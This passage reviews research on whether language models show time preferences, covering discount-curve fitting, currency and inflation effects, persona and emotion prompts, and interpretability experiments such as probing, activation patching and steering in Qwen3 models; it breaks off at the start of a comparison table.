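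Mazeika and colleagues then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic function to each model's discount factors and compared the average errors. The hyperbolic function fitted GPT-4o's discount factors closely, while the exponential fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit was generally better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in a wider set of economic experiments, where larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

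Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found no such trend. They compared each model's answers to two versions of the same management decision and scored the difference from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. For hyperbolic discounting, 20 models averaged 0.24. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 0.03, but Phi-3.5, also a small model, scored highest, at 0.80. These scores measure the change between two answers rather than the shape of a whole discount curve, so they don't directly contradict the trend with MMLU.

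The difference between the two curves is easier to see in the amount a chooser demands for waiting. Under hyperbolic discounting, the price of $1,000 now is

later amount = $1,000 × (1 + k × delay)

which is simple interest. Under exponential discounting it is compound interest. The table compares a hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.05 per month to an exponential chooser who agrees at six months.

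| Delay | Hyperbolic chooser demands | Exponential chooser demands |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1,150 | $1,140 |
| 6 months | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| 12 months | $1,600 | $1,690 |
| 60 months | $4,000 | $13,786 |

Over a year, the two choosers never differ by more than about 6%, which a little noise in the choices would hide, but at five years they are far apart. An experiment with short delays could therefore favour either curve almost by chance, while one with long delays should give a clearer answer. Mazeika and colleagues used delays of up to five years. Ross and colleagues, who used delays of up to 50 years, also found that a hyperbola fitted GPT-4's answers well.

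Long delays cause a different problem if the offers are too small. Mazeika and colleagues' highest offer was $30,000. An exponential discounter with an annual rate of 200%, close to GPT-4's rate in Goli and Singh's token questions, would refuse this sum at any delay over about three years and would want $243,000 after five. At those delays it never switches to the later payment, so its indifference point can't be estimated from the data. If the fitting procedure places that point near the largest offer, the curve flattens at long delays and a steep exponential discounter looks hyperbolic.

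Excluding models could have a similar effect. Mazeika and colleagues left models out of the main analysis if their answers did not produce consistent discount curves, and *EconEvals* calculates an interest rate only for models whose choices are sufficiently consistent. These exclusions are sensible because a curve fitted to erratic answers means little. But a rule that rejects models with missing indifference points would remove steep exponential discounters first, because the amounts they require exceed the largest offer at shorter delays. The hyperbolic pattern would then describe only the remaining models.

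These results don't show that GPT-4o is an exponential discounter. The two sets of results may differ because the models differ, or because the prompts lead some models to use compound interest and others to add a fixed amount per month. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also suggest that another kind of function may fit AI models better than the ones developed for people. Fitting both curves to the same models' answers, over the same delays and with offers high enough to reach every indifference point, would settle much of the dispute.

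Mazeika and colleagues interpret hyperbolic discounting as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the discount curve can't show this unless the discount rate is also known. A hyperbolic chooser with a discount parameter k of 0.5 per month values a reward five years away at 3% of its amount, while an exponential chooser with an annual discount rate of 10% values it at 62%.

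### Currency, number and real value

Changing the currency in a question can change the name of the unit, the number in front of it and what the money will buy. The table shows how to separate these changes, starting from a payment of $10. The florin is an invented currency.

| New payment | Unit | Number | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 florins, each worth $1 | changed | same | same |
| 1,000 cents | changed | changed | same |
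| $1,000 | same | changed | changed |
| $10 after all prices have doubled | same | same | changed |

The usual test of the magnitude effect changes the number and the real value together, as in the third row. Expressing both payments in cents would help separate the two effects. If a model became more patient when $10 and $15 were written as 1,000 and 1,500 cents, it would be responding to the size of the number or the name of the unit, because the money is the same. People may do this too. Stevens and colleagues (2021) describe research in which people focus on numbers and neglect units, including units of time, so that a cost per day appeals to them more than the same cost per month.

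There is little direct evidence on how currency affects time preferences in language models. GPT-4's discount rate was lower with dollars than with tokens, but Goli and Singh do not state whether it answered the dollar questions directly or reasoned first. Its answers imply that $1,000 in a year was worth about $457 now. In the pool of strong-FTR languages, which includes English, 1,000 tokens in a year were worth about 325 now when the model answered directly and 420 when it reasoned first. The model was therefore much more patient with dollars than in its direct answers about tokens, but only slightly more patient than in its reasoned ones.

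Neither comparison is properly matched, because the pool contains eleven other languages. The right comparison is with the English results for tokens, which Goli and Singh show only on a graph. Tokens also differ from dollars in having no stated value, so the model may treat 1,000 of them as a trivial prize, and a magnitude effect would then make it less patient.

The comparison between dollars and kroner is even harder to interpret, because 1,000 kroner are worth about a seventh as much as 1,000 dollars. A magnitude effect would therefore predict a higher discount rate with kroner, but the change of language or noise could also produce one.

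Research on money illusion, the tendency to judge sums by their face value and ignore inflation, tests the difference between number and real value more directly. Ciganovic and colleagues gave twelve scenarios to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every scenario in ten separate chats, for a total of 60 answers per scenario.

The models usually adjusted for inflation when the question called for a calculation. In one scenario, one seller loses 23% on a house while prices in general fall by 25%, and another gains 23% while prices rise by 25%. The first seller does better in real terms. This seller's deal was ranked the best of three in 98% of the models' answers, compared with 37% of people's answers in the original survey.

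Face value mattered more in questions about feelings. In one example, Ann gets a 2% raise with no inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise with 4% inflation. The models picked Ann as better off economically in 98% of answers, but picked Barbara as happier in 53%. A model that correctly predicts how people feel would also pick Barbara as happier, so the second result may not be an illusion. It becomes a problem only if the model then chooses on someone's behalf as though the larger nominal raise were worth more.

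One of the twelve scenarios involves a delayed payment, although none offers a choice between sooner and later money. In that one, a company will sell computer systems for delivery in two years, when prices will probably be about 20% higher. It can fix the price at $1,200 now or accept the market price on delivery. Ciganovic and colleagues described the same two contracts in three ways.

| Wording | Models choosing the market price | People choosing the market price |
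|---|---|---|
| Emphasizes real profit | 100% | 81% |
| Neutral | 72% | 54% |
| Emphasizes dollars received | 60% | 59% |

A standard question about time preference offers a fixed sum later and usually leaves out inflation, so the sum is certain in dollars but uncertain in what it will buy. If a model's answers reflect a required real return of 5% and assumed inflation of 10%, its measured discount rate will be 15.5% a year. If another model's answers reflect the same real return but ignore inflation, its measured rate will be 5%. The two rates differ by a factor of about three, although the models are equally patient.

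## Personas, roles and instructions

Questions about money usually don't specify inflation, and they often don't specify whose choice it is. Researchers can specify the chooser with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, role or AI. They have compared models' answers as a man, a finance minister, a heroin user and a rational investor. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a persona prompt can be an instruction to choose for oneself, to choose as the person described would, or to choose on behalf of a user.

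### Three requests

One Kirby item offers $55 today or $75 in 61 days. Anyone with a discount rate (k) above 0.006 takes the $55, and heroin patients in the human research had a k of about 0.025. A model predicting such a patient's choice should therefore answer $55. A model advising the same patient might well recommend the $75, because few investments return 36% in two months, although rent due this week could change that. If the model has a preference of its own, the patient's history is irrelevant to it.

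How to interpret a shift in answers between prompts depends on what the model was asked to do. When a model chooses for itself, a shift caused by irrelevant wording is evidence against a stable preference. When it chooses as someone else would, a shift may be what the researcher asked for, and judging it requires data from real people of that kind. When it chooses for a user, the answer should change with the user's debts, deadlines and goals, but not with the user's name. *EconEvals* tests whether the name changes the answer. Advice also shouldn't copy the habits of similar people, because the model would then always tell the most impatient users to take the money now.

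A model asked to choose for itself may reject the premise that it can receive money, and a discount rate estimated from such answers would be meaningless. In a sample answer from *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-8B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, with no delay on either. It reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and answered "Indifferent".

An instruction such as "be future-oriented" tells the model which preference to show, so a shift in its answers measures how well it follows instructions.

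### A price list in cents

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba. Its price list had eight questions, each offering a choice between 20 cents or less in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The model had to reply with only the number of the question at which it first switched to the later payment.

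If A is the earlier payment in cents, a hyperbolic chooser is indifferent when A/(1 + 7k) = 20/(1 + 28k), which gives

k = (20 − A) / (28A − 140)

The table shows this k for each question, and the annual rate at which an exponential chooser would be indifferent.

| Question | Payment in one week | Extra for waiting | k at indifference | Annual rate at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cents | 0% | 0 | 0% |
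| 2 | 19 cents | 5% | 0.0026 | 143% |
| 3 | 18 cents | 11% | 0.0055 | 520% |
| 4 | 17 cents | 18% | 0.0089 | 1,570% |
| 5 | 16 cents | 25% | 0.0130 | 4,700% |
| 6 | 15 cents | 33% | 0.0179 | 14,500% |
| 7 | 14 cents | 43% | 0.0238 | 48,000% |
| 8 | 13 cents | 54% | 0.0313 | 175,000% |

A consistent chooser switches to the later payment at the first question where the listed rate exceeds their own discount rate. Danish adults, with rates of 25% to 28% a year, would switch at question 2. Kirby's human controls, with a k of 0.013, would be almost exactly indifferent at question 5. Switching at question 1 would mean waiting three more weeks for no extra money, so that answer probably indicates a misunderstanding.

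Twelve instructions preceded the list. Some assigned the model the identity of a man, a woman, or a human living in Iran, the USA or Europe. Others told it to be a finance minister, to act as an AI agent or assistant, or to forget that it was an AI and simulate a human, either in normal times or during a national disaster. One asked for step-by-step thinking, and the last two told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model received between 464 and 676 requests, or roughly 40 to 55 per instruction if they were spread evenly.

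Mazyaki and colleagues converted each switch point into a discount factor and then defined

manipulability = average discount factor when future-oriented − average discount factor when present-oriented

The discount factors in their setup ranged from 0.62 to 0.95, so the highest possible score was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before they answer, came near it. The discount factors of most other models hardly changed, and some changed in the wrong direction. GPT-4o, for example, discounted more steeply when prompted to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers were scattered even for the same question.

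DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini also responded to some of the roles, leaning towards the earlier payment in the disaster role and the later one in the finance minister role. No model's choices changed with the country.

The single-number format may explain some of the failures. Patient answers are low numbers on this list, so a model that loosely associates "future-oriented" with a later question would answer 7 or 8 and score as very impatient. This could be why GPT-4o moved the wrong way, and reversing the order of the questions would test that explanation. The format also favours models with a separate reasoning stage, because finding the switch point means comparing eight pairs and the reply could contain only a number. Even the step-by-step prompt included an instruction not to show the steps, so the other models had nowhere to write them. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with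 the list more than a fixed time preference.

The lack of any response to country is also weak evidence, because the list is so coarse that a model could adjust for differences between countries and still give the same number for each. People with annual discount rates of 25% and 100% would both switch at question 2. Inflation of 40% a year raises prices by about 2% in three weeks, which is less than the smallest premium on the list, 5%.

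The tiny stakes add to the problem. Waiting earns at most seven cents, and a person might reasonably decide that this isn't worth having to remember a second payment date. A finance minister's patience with a national budget is also weak evidence of how the minister would treat 20 cents. The model probably chooses later payments in that role because of a general association between finance ministers and prudence.

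A high manipulability score isn't clearly desirable either. To score near 0.33, a model given the present-oriented instruction has to prefer 14 cents in one week to 20 cents in four, which implies an annual discount rate above 48,000%. Few people would mean that by "present-oriented". Mazyaki and colleagues are also interested in AI assistants, but they prompt the model to answer as the person, and a model could imitate an impatient user perfectly while still giving that user bad advice.

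After recording the answers, the researchers asked the models to explain them. The original question was which option "you" would prefer, but several explanations described the answers as predictions about people. A DeepSeek model that had answered 7 on one occasion and 5 on another wrote that it had estimated a typical human response, and it cited research on hyperbolic discounting. A Qwen3 model explained its answers of 5 and 4 similarly. Explanations given afterwards can't show what produced the answers. DeepSeek's explanation also fits its answer of 7 poorly, because it described people as more patient when both payments lie in the future, as they did here, which is a reason to switch before question 7. Even so, a model may well treat a request to choose for itself as a request to choose as most people would.

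The same doubt applies to the instruction to act as an AI agent, which led DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini to give future-oriented answers. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that models able to understand time orientation adopt a long view for themselves. But an AI agent is a role assigned in the prompt, just as a finance minister is, and people often portray AI as calculating and patient, so the result may show only how these models play that role.

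### The heroin-user persona

Researchers can judge a persona better when they have measurements of the people it describes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models the Kirby questionnaire twice, once with the default persona of a 35-year-old with a stable job and once with that of a heroin user in treatment. The last two columns of the table convert each k into the payment in 30 days that would match $50 now.

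| Chooser | k, default or control | k, heroin | Ratio | Matches $50, default or control | Matches $50, heroin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 | $53.75 | $56.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 | $52.40 | $53.75 |
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 | $69.50 | $87.50 |

The ratios look similar, but even when answering as a heroin user, both models were much more patient than the human controls without an addiction. The ratios are also less precise than they appear. The questionnaire's nine levels of k are about 2.5 times apart, and a consistent chooser who moves by one level changes only three of the 27 answers, so a rise of 1.6 times could come from changing two or three answers.

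The persona may have moved the models' usual answers in the direction most people would guess, given the common belief that addiction makes people impulsive. This is a simpler explanation than that the models reproduced a published result. Research on heroin users and the Kirby questionnaire is likely to be in their training text, but if they had reproduced it, they should have matched its levels as well as its direction, and their k values were five to ten times too low.

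A simulated chooser would be an imagined person whose time preference stays the same from one question to the next. The flip points, where a model's answer changed, test this more finely. The table shows the median k at the flip points, with the number of questions that had a flip point in brackets.

| Model and answer format | Default persona | Heroin persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 0.018 (26 of 27) | 0.033 (24 of 27) |
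| Qwen3-4B, reasoned | 0.037 (10 of 27) | 0.117 (3 of 27) |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 0.057 (8 of 27) | 0.002 (9 of 27) |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoned | 0.046 (12 of 27) | 0.012 (13 of 27) |

The persona made the smaller model less patient and the larger one more patient. The sizes of these changes are unreliable because each median covers a different set of questions, and one covers only three. But Qwen3-8B changed in the opposite direction on the standard questionnaire score, with the same persona and the same direct answers.

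The written reasoning makes it even less likely that the model is simulating one consistent chooser. As the heroin user, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control. On another question it took $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days, and its reasoning mentioned both buying drugs and avoiding relapse. No single k fits both choices, because the first requires a k of zero or less and the second a k above 0.2. Text about addiction includes stories of both craving and recovery, and the model seems to have used whichever the question brought up. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the persona's effects unreliable, but they claim this only for these two related models.

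Researchers could help separate these explanations by testing a persona from a group whose measured patience contradicts its reputation. A model whose answers matched the measurements would probably be drawing on research, while answers that matched the reputation would come from a stereotype. Unpublished measurements would make a stricter test, since no model could have learned them. To test whether the model is simulating a chooser, researchers could ask the same persona new questions with unfamiliar amounts and check whether a single discount rate, k, fits all the answers.

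### Induced emotions

People who feel sad tend to become less willing to wait for money, and *Sparks of Rationality* tests whether the same is true of models. It uses two methods to induce an emotion. The first is a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a human with that emotion and supplies statements that express it. The second changes the model's internal activity directly.

The analysis fits the probability of a later choice to the delay in days, d, and the premium for waiting, r:

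P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))

For an ordinary discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, because longer delays make waiting less attractive and larger premiums make it more so. The premium at which the chooser is indifferent is

r = −(b₀ + b₁d) / b₂

With b₀ = −1, b₁ = −0.02 and b₂ = 0.05 per percentage point, the chooser needs a premium of 32% to wait 30 days and 56% to wait 90 days. If b₁ were +0.005, the required premium would fall from 17% at 30 days to 11% at 90 days. Qwen3-4B showed this backward pattern. Most of the other models showed no orderly trade-off either. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays whether or not it reasoned first, although the size of the premiums differed between the two modes.

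The design may have made the expected shape harder to find. In one set of questions, the researchers cycled through seven delays as the immediate amount rose. If they used the delays in the order listed, $25 in 7 days was 127% or 39% more than the immediate amount, and $25 in 180 days was 47% or 4% more. Longer delays would then go with smaller premiums, making the effects of delay and premium harder to separate. A second set avoided this problem by combining every pair of amounts with every pair of dates.

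An effect of sadness on patience is hard to define when a model doesn't make an orderly trade-off, choosing the later option more often as the premium per day rises. Such a model might choose "today" more often after a sad prompt because the prompt makes that word more likely, without weighing the premium. Inducing sadness also did not consistently produce the missing trade-off.

Sample reasoning from Qwen3-8B shows how an emotion prompt can change the model's choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Without an emotion prompt, the model worked out that $105 was better at any realistic interest rate, but it answered "Indifferent" because the question gave no rate. When prompted to feel fear, it considered how a frightened person would decide, concluded that fear could favour either option, and took the $100. When the researchers induced fear internally, the model also took the $100, but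 its reasoning became agitated and strayed from the question.

*Sparks of Rationality* compares the prompt's effect to applying a theory of how emotions influence people, and the internal method's effect to simulating the emotion. A model given a persona can likewise reach the expected answer by applying a rule such as "frightened people want certainty", without any internal process that works like fear. Such rules can also exaggerate the emotion's effect. In choices between a gamble and a sure sum, the fear prompt made Qwen3-4B refuse nearly every gamble, but when fear was induced internally, its choices still depended on the expected payoff.

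### Instructions to be rational

A role can change how well a model handles a question as well as what it prefers. The investment test from Rios-Sialer and colleagues included framings in which an individual, a household head or a committee made the decision. Most models got better at choosing the payment that suited the deadline under the committee framing, and worse when the prompt emphasized personal choice. The sooner payment was correct for the shorter deadlines, so a researcher who looked only at the share of later choices would mistake the improvement under the committee framing for impatience.

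Telling a model to be rational is meant to produce such an improvement. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested this instruction on twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. Only one of their six preference questions concerned time. It offered a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Many people take the $100 in the first choice and the $110 in the second, a reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

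Without any role, GPT-4 made the same choice both times in all 100 trials. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their choice, as people do, in all 100, and Llama 3 70B did so in 93. When the researchers told the models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility, rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points across all twelve models and six questions. Telling them to be a real-world retail investor lowered rational answers by 3.9 points.

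Bini and colleagues do not report these effects separately for the time question. The gain on that question could be about 26 points, if the whole 4.3-point gain came from it, or zero, if the whole gain came from the five questions about risk. The wording gives little reason to expect a large gain on time, because expected utility is a rule for weighing uncertain outcomes. It doesn't determine how much a delay should reduce a reward's value, or require the discount rate to stay constant.

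In a further test with three of the risk questions, the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human biases to the rational-investor instruction and told the models to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by 29 points. Describing human behaviour to a model can apparently make it more likely to reproduce that behaviour, even when it is told not to. It may therefore be hard to separate a model's knowledge of research from its simulation of a person, since a model given the heroin persona could use what it has learned about heroin users to play one. Researchers could test this by adding the human results to the heroin prompt and checking whether Qwen3-4B's k rises from 0.0041 towards 0.025.

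## What inside a model corresponds to a time preference

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone how it arrived at them. When a model's weights are public, they can also examine its internal calculations to see whether any part works like a time preference.

### Probes, patching and steering

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that often chose money arriving after the deadline, uses 2,560 numbers per token and updates them in 36 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP step, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a score for every possible next token.

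A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations at one layer of a model, for example to tell short-term from long-term text. If the probe works on new examples, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs two prompts that lead to different choices, copies some activations from one run (the donor) into the other, and sees how far the choice moves. With y as the gap between the scores of the two answers,

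recovery = (y after patching − y before) / (y in the donor run − y before)

If the gap is −4 before patching, +4 in the donor run and +2 after patching, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. The result applies only to what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts matters a lot.

Steering changes a model's activations directly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. The model processes the question once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient answer, and the researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other. The average difference over 250 such examples is a steering vector. The researcher can then add this vector to the activations while the model answers other questions. If the answers shift, adding the vector affects the model's choices, but the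 vector may also represent things other than patience, and the model may not normally use it when choosing.

### Where Qwen3-4B handles deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used all three methods on Instruct-2507. They trained the probes on 300 pairs of answers, each with one short-term and one long-term answer that never mention time. In one pair, an organization focuses on "firefighting and troubleshooting" in one answer and on "culture-building and capability development" in the other. The best probe, at layer 26, distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy, and it scored above 95% on answers that did mention time.

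These probes were applied to answers the researchers had supplied, before the model had chosen anything. They show that the model distinguishes the two kinds of text, which even a completely impatient model would need to do. The probes were already about 80% accurate at the first layer, so much of the difference lies in the words themselves.

The patching prompts asked the head of a household to choose between two investments. In one pair, the model chose $20,000 in six months when the prompt set an eight-month deadline, and $500,000 in ten years when it set none. Copying activations from the first run into the second, at the last token before the choice, recovered about 10% of the difference between the two answers at layer 20 and nearly all of it at layer 24. Across 71 pairs, replacing the output of the attention step in layer 24 had the largest effect of any single component, removing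 about 56% of the difference.

The researchers also used attribution, a faster method that estimates the effects of patching from gradients. Probing, patching and two rounds of attribution all pointed to layers 17–35. That range is only a rough location, because it covers more than half of the network, including all the later layers, where any choice might be expected to form. Patching and both rounds of attribution also identified attention in layer 24, which is more informative.

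Layer 24 may not be specific to preferences, however. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also had the model classify goals, such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term. This task involves no reward, yet attention in layer 24 again mattered most. The layer may hold information about time, or the model may use it to choose between two answers in many kinds of task. Patching a choice unrelated to time, such as between two car colours, would help to distinguish these explanations. Probes in layers 19–31 also detected, with about 95% accuracy, whether a chain of mathematical reasoning contained an error, so this region carries other kinds of information too.

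The patching results are also better evidence about deadlines than about patience. Both prompts had a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and only ten pairs had no deadline in either prompt. Someone who doesn't discount the future at all would still take the $20,000 if the money had to arrive within eight months, so patching a pair with deadlines shows where the model applies the deadline. In the ten pairs without deadlines, the effects were weaker and came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22.

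### From an ordered deadline to a two-way choice

To see how the model represents deadlines, Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded activations for 4,588 investment prompts. The deadlines ranged from one second to five centuries, and some prompts had none. They then plotted the activations in two or three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

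The deadlines formed clusters in order, from seconds to centuries. Within the prompt, short deadlines were at one end of the main direction after some sections and at the other end after others. The order settled at the four tokens that mark the boundary between the user's turn and the assistant's. At the first of these tokens, the deadlines were in order, but the prompts that led to the sooner choice overlapped with those that led to the later one. By the fourth, the two groups had separated. The output of the attention steps changed over the same tokens, and the researchers conclude that attention turns the graded deadline into a preference for the sooner or the later choice there.

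A patching test on one pair of prompts partly supports this account. Patching had an effect mainly at the words stating the deadline and around the start of the reply. But the plots are only descriptive, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two or three can distort shapes. At the fourth token, the two groups were separate from the early layers onward, well before the layers where patching starts to affect the choice. Part of the separation may therefore reflect something in the prompt that tends to accompany the choice, such as the length of the deadline.

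### Steering towards the long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for short-term answers from those for long-term answers. They tested it on 20 new questions, comparing the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer with that of the short-term answer. At layer 22, with the strongest setting in the main test, the difference rose from 0.17 to 1.39. The increase of 1.22 multiplies the relative odds of the long-term answer by

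e^1.22 ≈ 3.4

Because the score is an average over tokens, this figure describes a typical token in the answer and doesn't measure how often the model would change its choice.

Steering worked less well at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. At a strength of 20, the score reached 0.68 at layer 22 but only 0.40 at layer 26. One explanation is that the model's choice is largely determined by layer 26, so the information is easy to read but changing it has little effect. Another is that activations tend to be smaller in earlier layers, so adding the same vector changes them proportionally more. The best layer could be earlier than 22, since layer 19, the earliest layer the researchers tested, scored 0.72 at the same strength.

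These questions were about plans and priorities. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tested whether a similar vector also changes choices about money, using the larger Qwen3-32B. Without steering, the model was indifferent between an immediate sum and a later one when the later sum was, on average, 2.67 times as large, across delays from an hour to ten years. At layer 40, steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random vectors of the same size had smaller effects, with no consistent direction.

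Most of the change came at long delays. This is evidence that the vector affects how the model weighs time, because a vector that only made "now" a more likely answer should have about the same effect at one hour as at ten years. But the vector probably changes more than patience. The long-term answers used to build it were also less urgent and more abstract, and at moderate strength it improved the model's travel itineraries on a set of common-sense checks. The experiment did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term.

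### Why a readable deadline is not a preference

To have a time preference, a model must represent both money and delay, combine them and choose consistently on that basis. Instruct-2507 represents deadlines in order, but with deadlines of one to five years its choices depended mostly on which option was presented first. A model can therefore represent delay without relying on it much when choosing.

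These experiments have not found an internal quantity that combines the amount and the delay. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.013 per day values $50 now and $69.50 in 30 days equally. If a model discounted this way, some part of its activations should represent the two offers as equally valuable. Copying that part from one offer to the other should leave the choice unchanged, while copying it from a more valuable offer should make the model more likely to accept. Researchers could test this with many equally valuable combinations of amount and delay.

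### When discounting reflects risk

A model might also turn down later money because it treats the payment as uncertain. Leng and Nguyen used prompts that drew out cautious or risk-seeking answers to train a probe in several language models. The probe gave them a direction in the activations that ordered the models' choices between lotteries. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the implied discount rate, and steering towards risk aversion raised it. The same steering had only a weak effect on how the models shared money with others.

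Leng and Nguyen describe this as the reverse of the human pattern, in which more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. The result also makes it less likely that the direction merely represents a stereotype of prudence, since steering towards caution should then have made the models save more and wait longer.

An assumed risk of non-payment would explain the result. Suppose a chooser doesn't mind waiting but assumes a 20% chance that $100 due in a year will never arrive. With the utility function that Song and colleagues fitted to choices between lotteries, in which a higher r means more aversion to risk, the certain payment today that would be equally good is

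$100 × 0.8^(1/(1−r))

| Attitude to risk | Equivalent payment today | Measured annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (r = −0.5) | $86 | 16% |
| Neutral (r = 0) | $80 | 25% |
| Risk-averse (r = 0.5) | $64 | 56% |

The measured discount rate more than triples from the first row to the last, although the chooser is equally willing to wait in each case. A researcher using a standard question about time preference would interpret the difference as impatience.

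The shape of the utility function could produce a similar result even if payment were certain, because a chooser who values each extra dollar less than the one before demands more dollars for waiting. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the steering with a prompt that guarantees both payments. If the effect depends on an assumed risk of non-payment, it should shrink, provided the guarantee removes that assumption.

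### Discounting as a calculation

Apparent discounting could also come partly from how a model handles numbers. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small model on a million made-up equations and no ordinary text. One equation was 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2, which has the same form as a sum of two discounted payments.

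The researchers then took questions that people had answered about choosing between money sooner and money later, and rewrote them as arithmetic with a discount factor of 0.85 per year. They used a regression on the model's activations as it processed each option to predict the share of people who chose that option. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained.

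| Method | Dataset with 221 people | Dataset with 12,906 people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Arithmetic model trained on corrupted answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Arithmetic model without training | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Hyperbolic formula | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, activations | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The arithmetic model did better than the hyperbolic formula, but the comparison is uneven because the regression could draw on 960 numbers for each question, while the formula has a single discount parameter. Flexibility alone doesn't explain the result, since the untrained model supplied just as many numbers and did far worse. Training on corrupted answers still gave fairly good results, so exposure to the numbers and the form of the equations accounted for much of the benefit.

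The two Llama rows show that information can be present in a model's activations without being used in its choices. A regression on the activations of this much larger general-purpose model predicted people's choices very well, but the model's own choices had almost no relation to what people chose.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at how the arithmetic model represented daily discount factors that followed an exponential curve. Its activations placed distant dates closer together than near ones, roughly as in a hyperbola. Imprecise calculation could produce the same shape. Suppose a chooser applies the 0.85 factor each year, an annual discount rate of about 18%, but its result for any delay lands halfway between the correct factor and 0.6. The factor for one year becomes 0.725 instead of 0.85, which implies an annual rate of 38%. The factor for ten years becomes about 0.40 instead of 0.20,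 which implies an annual rate of 10%. The chooser seems to discount hyperbolically, although the intended rate never changes.

This suggests that some of the hyperbolic pattern in models and people could come from difficulty with the calculation. Enke, Graeber and Oprea, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that this difficulty affects people's choices even when no payment is delayed. However, the arithmetic model can't explain why anyone discounts at all, because the researchers supplied the discount factor of 0.85. To test language models for the same difficulty, researchers could ask them what $100 payable today is worth after five successive cuts of 15%. If the errors followed the same curve as the models' answers about five years of delay, difficulty with the calculation would be a likely cause.

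### From small open models to frontier models

Outside researchers can run experiments on small open models that they can't run on closed frontier models. These experiments can show, for example, that a model may represent a deadline in detail and still not use it when choosing. They don't establish whether the same thing happens inside Claude or GPT models. Several frontier models almost always chose the payment that met the deadline, so an explanation of Instruct-2507's mistakes may not apply to them.

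Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The attention steps with the largest effects were always about 60–70% of the way through the network. Restoring a single attention step recovered up to about 90% of the difference between prompts in the smallest models, but only 18–30% in those with 4 billion parameters or more. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable because some of those models barely distinguished the prompts. Even so, the pattern suggests the computation is spread more widely in larger models, which would make it harder to find in a frontier model.

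Patching is also harder in models that reason before answering. The researchers chose Instruct-2507 partly because it answers without a separate reasoning stage, which keeps the tokens in the two runs aligned. In a model that reasons first, the choice may form over hundreds of tokens, and the text will differ from run to run. Larger open-weight reasoning models would be a closer test. Researchers could stop such a model just after it compares the two payments, change its activations, and let it continue to see whether the rest of its reasoning and its final choice change.

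## Tests of whether a stable preference lies underneath

Experiments on models' internals have not yet found a quantity that combines the size of a reward with its delay. If a model has a stable preference, its answers to many differently worded questions should also imply roughly the same discount rate.

### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a model has a stable preference, and that wording, option order and sampling only add error to its measurement. If so, the estimated discount rates should scatter around a single value, and averaging over many prompts should recover it.

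Another possibility is that training the model as an assistant gives it a default way of trading money against time, which it uses whenever the prompt doesn't say who is choosing. A persona or an instruction can replace this default, but the default returns when the researcher removes the persona or instruction.

A model may also have no preference apart from the context. Every prompt suggests some kind of chooser, even if it doesn't name one. A question about tokens may suggest a psychology experiment, and a question about $20,000 may suggest a financial adviser.

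| Test | Stable preference | Default chooser | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
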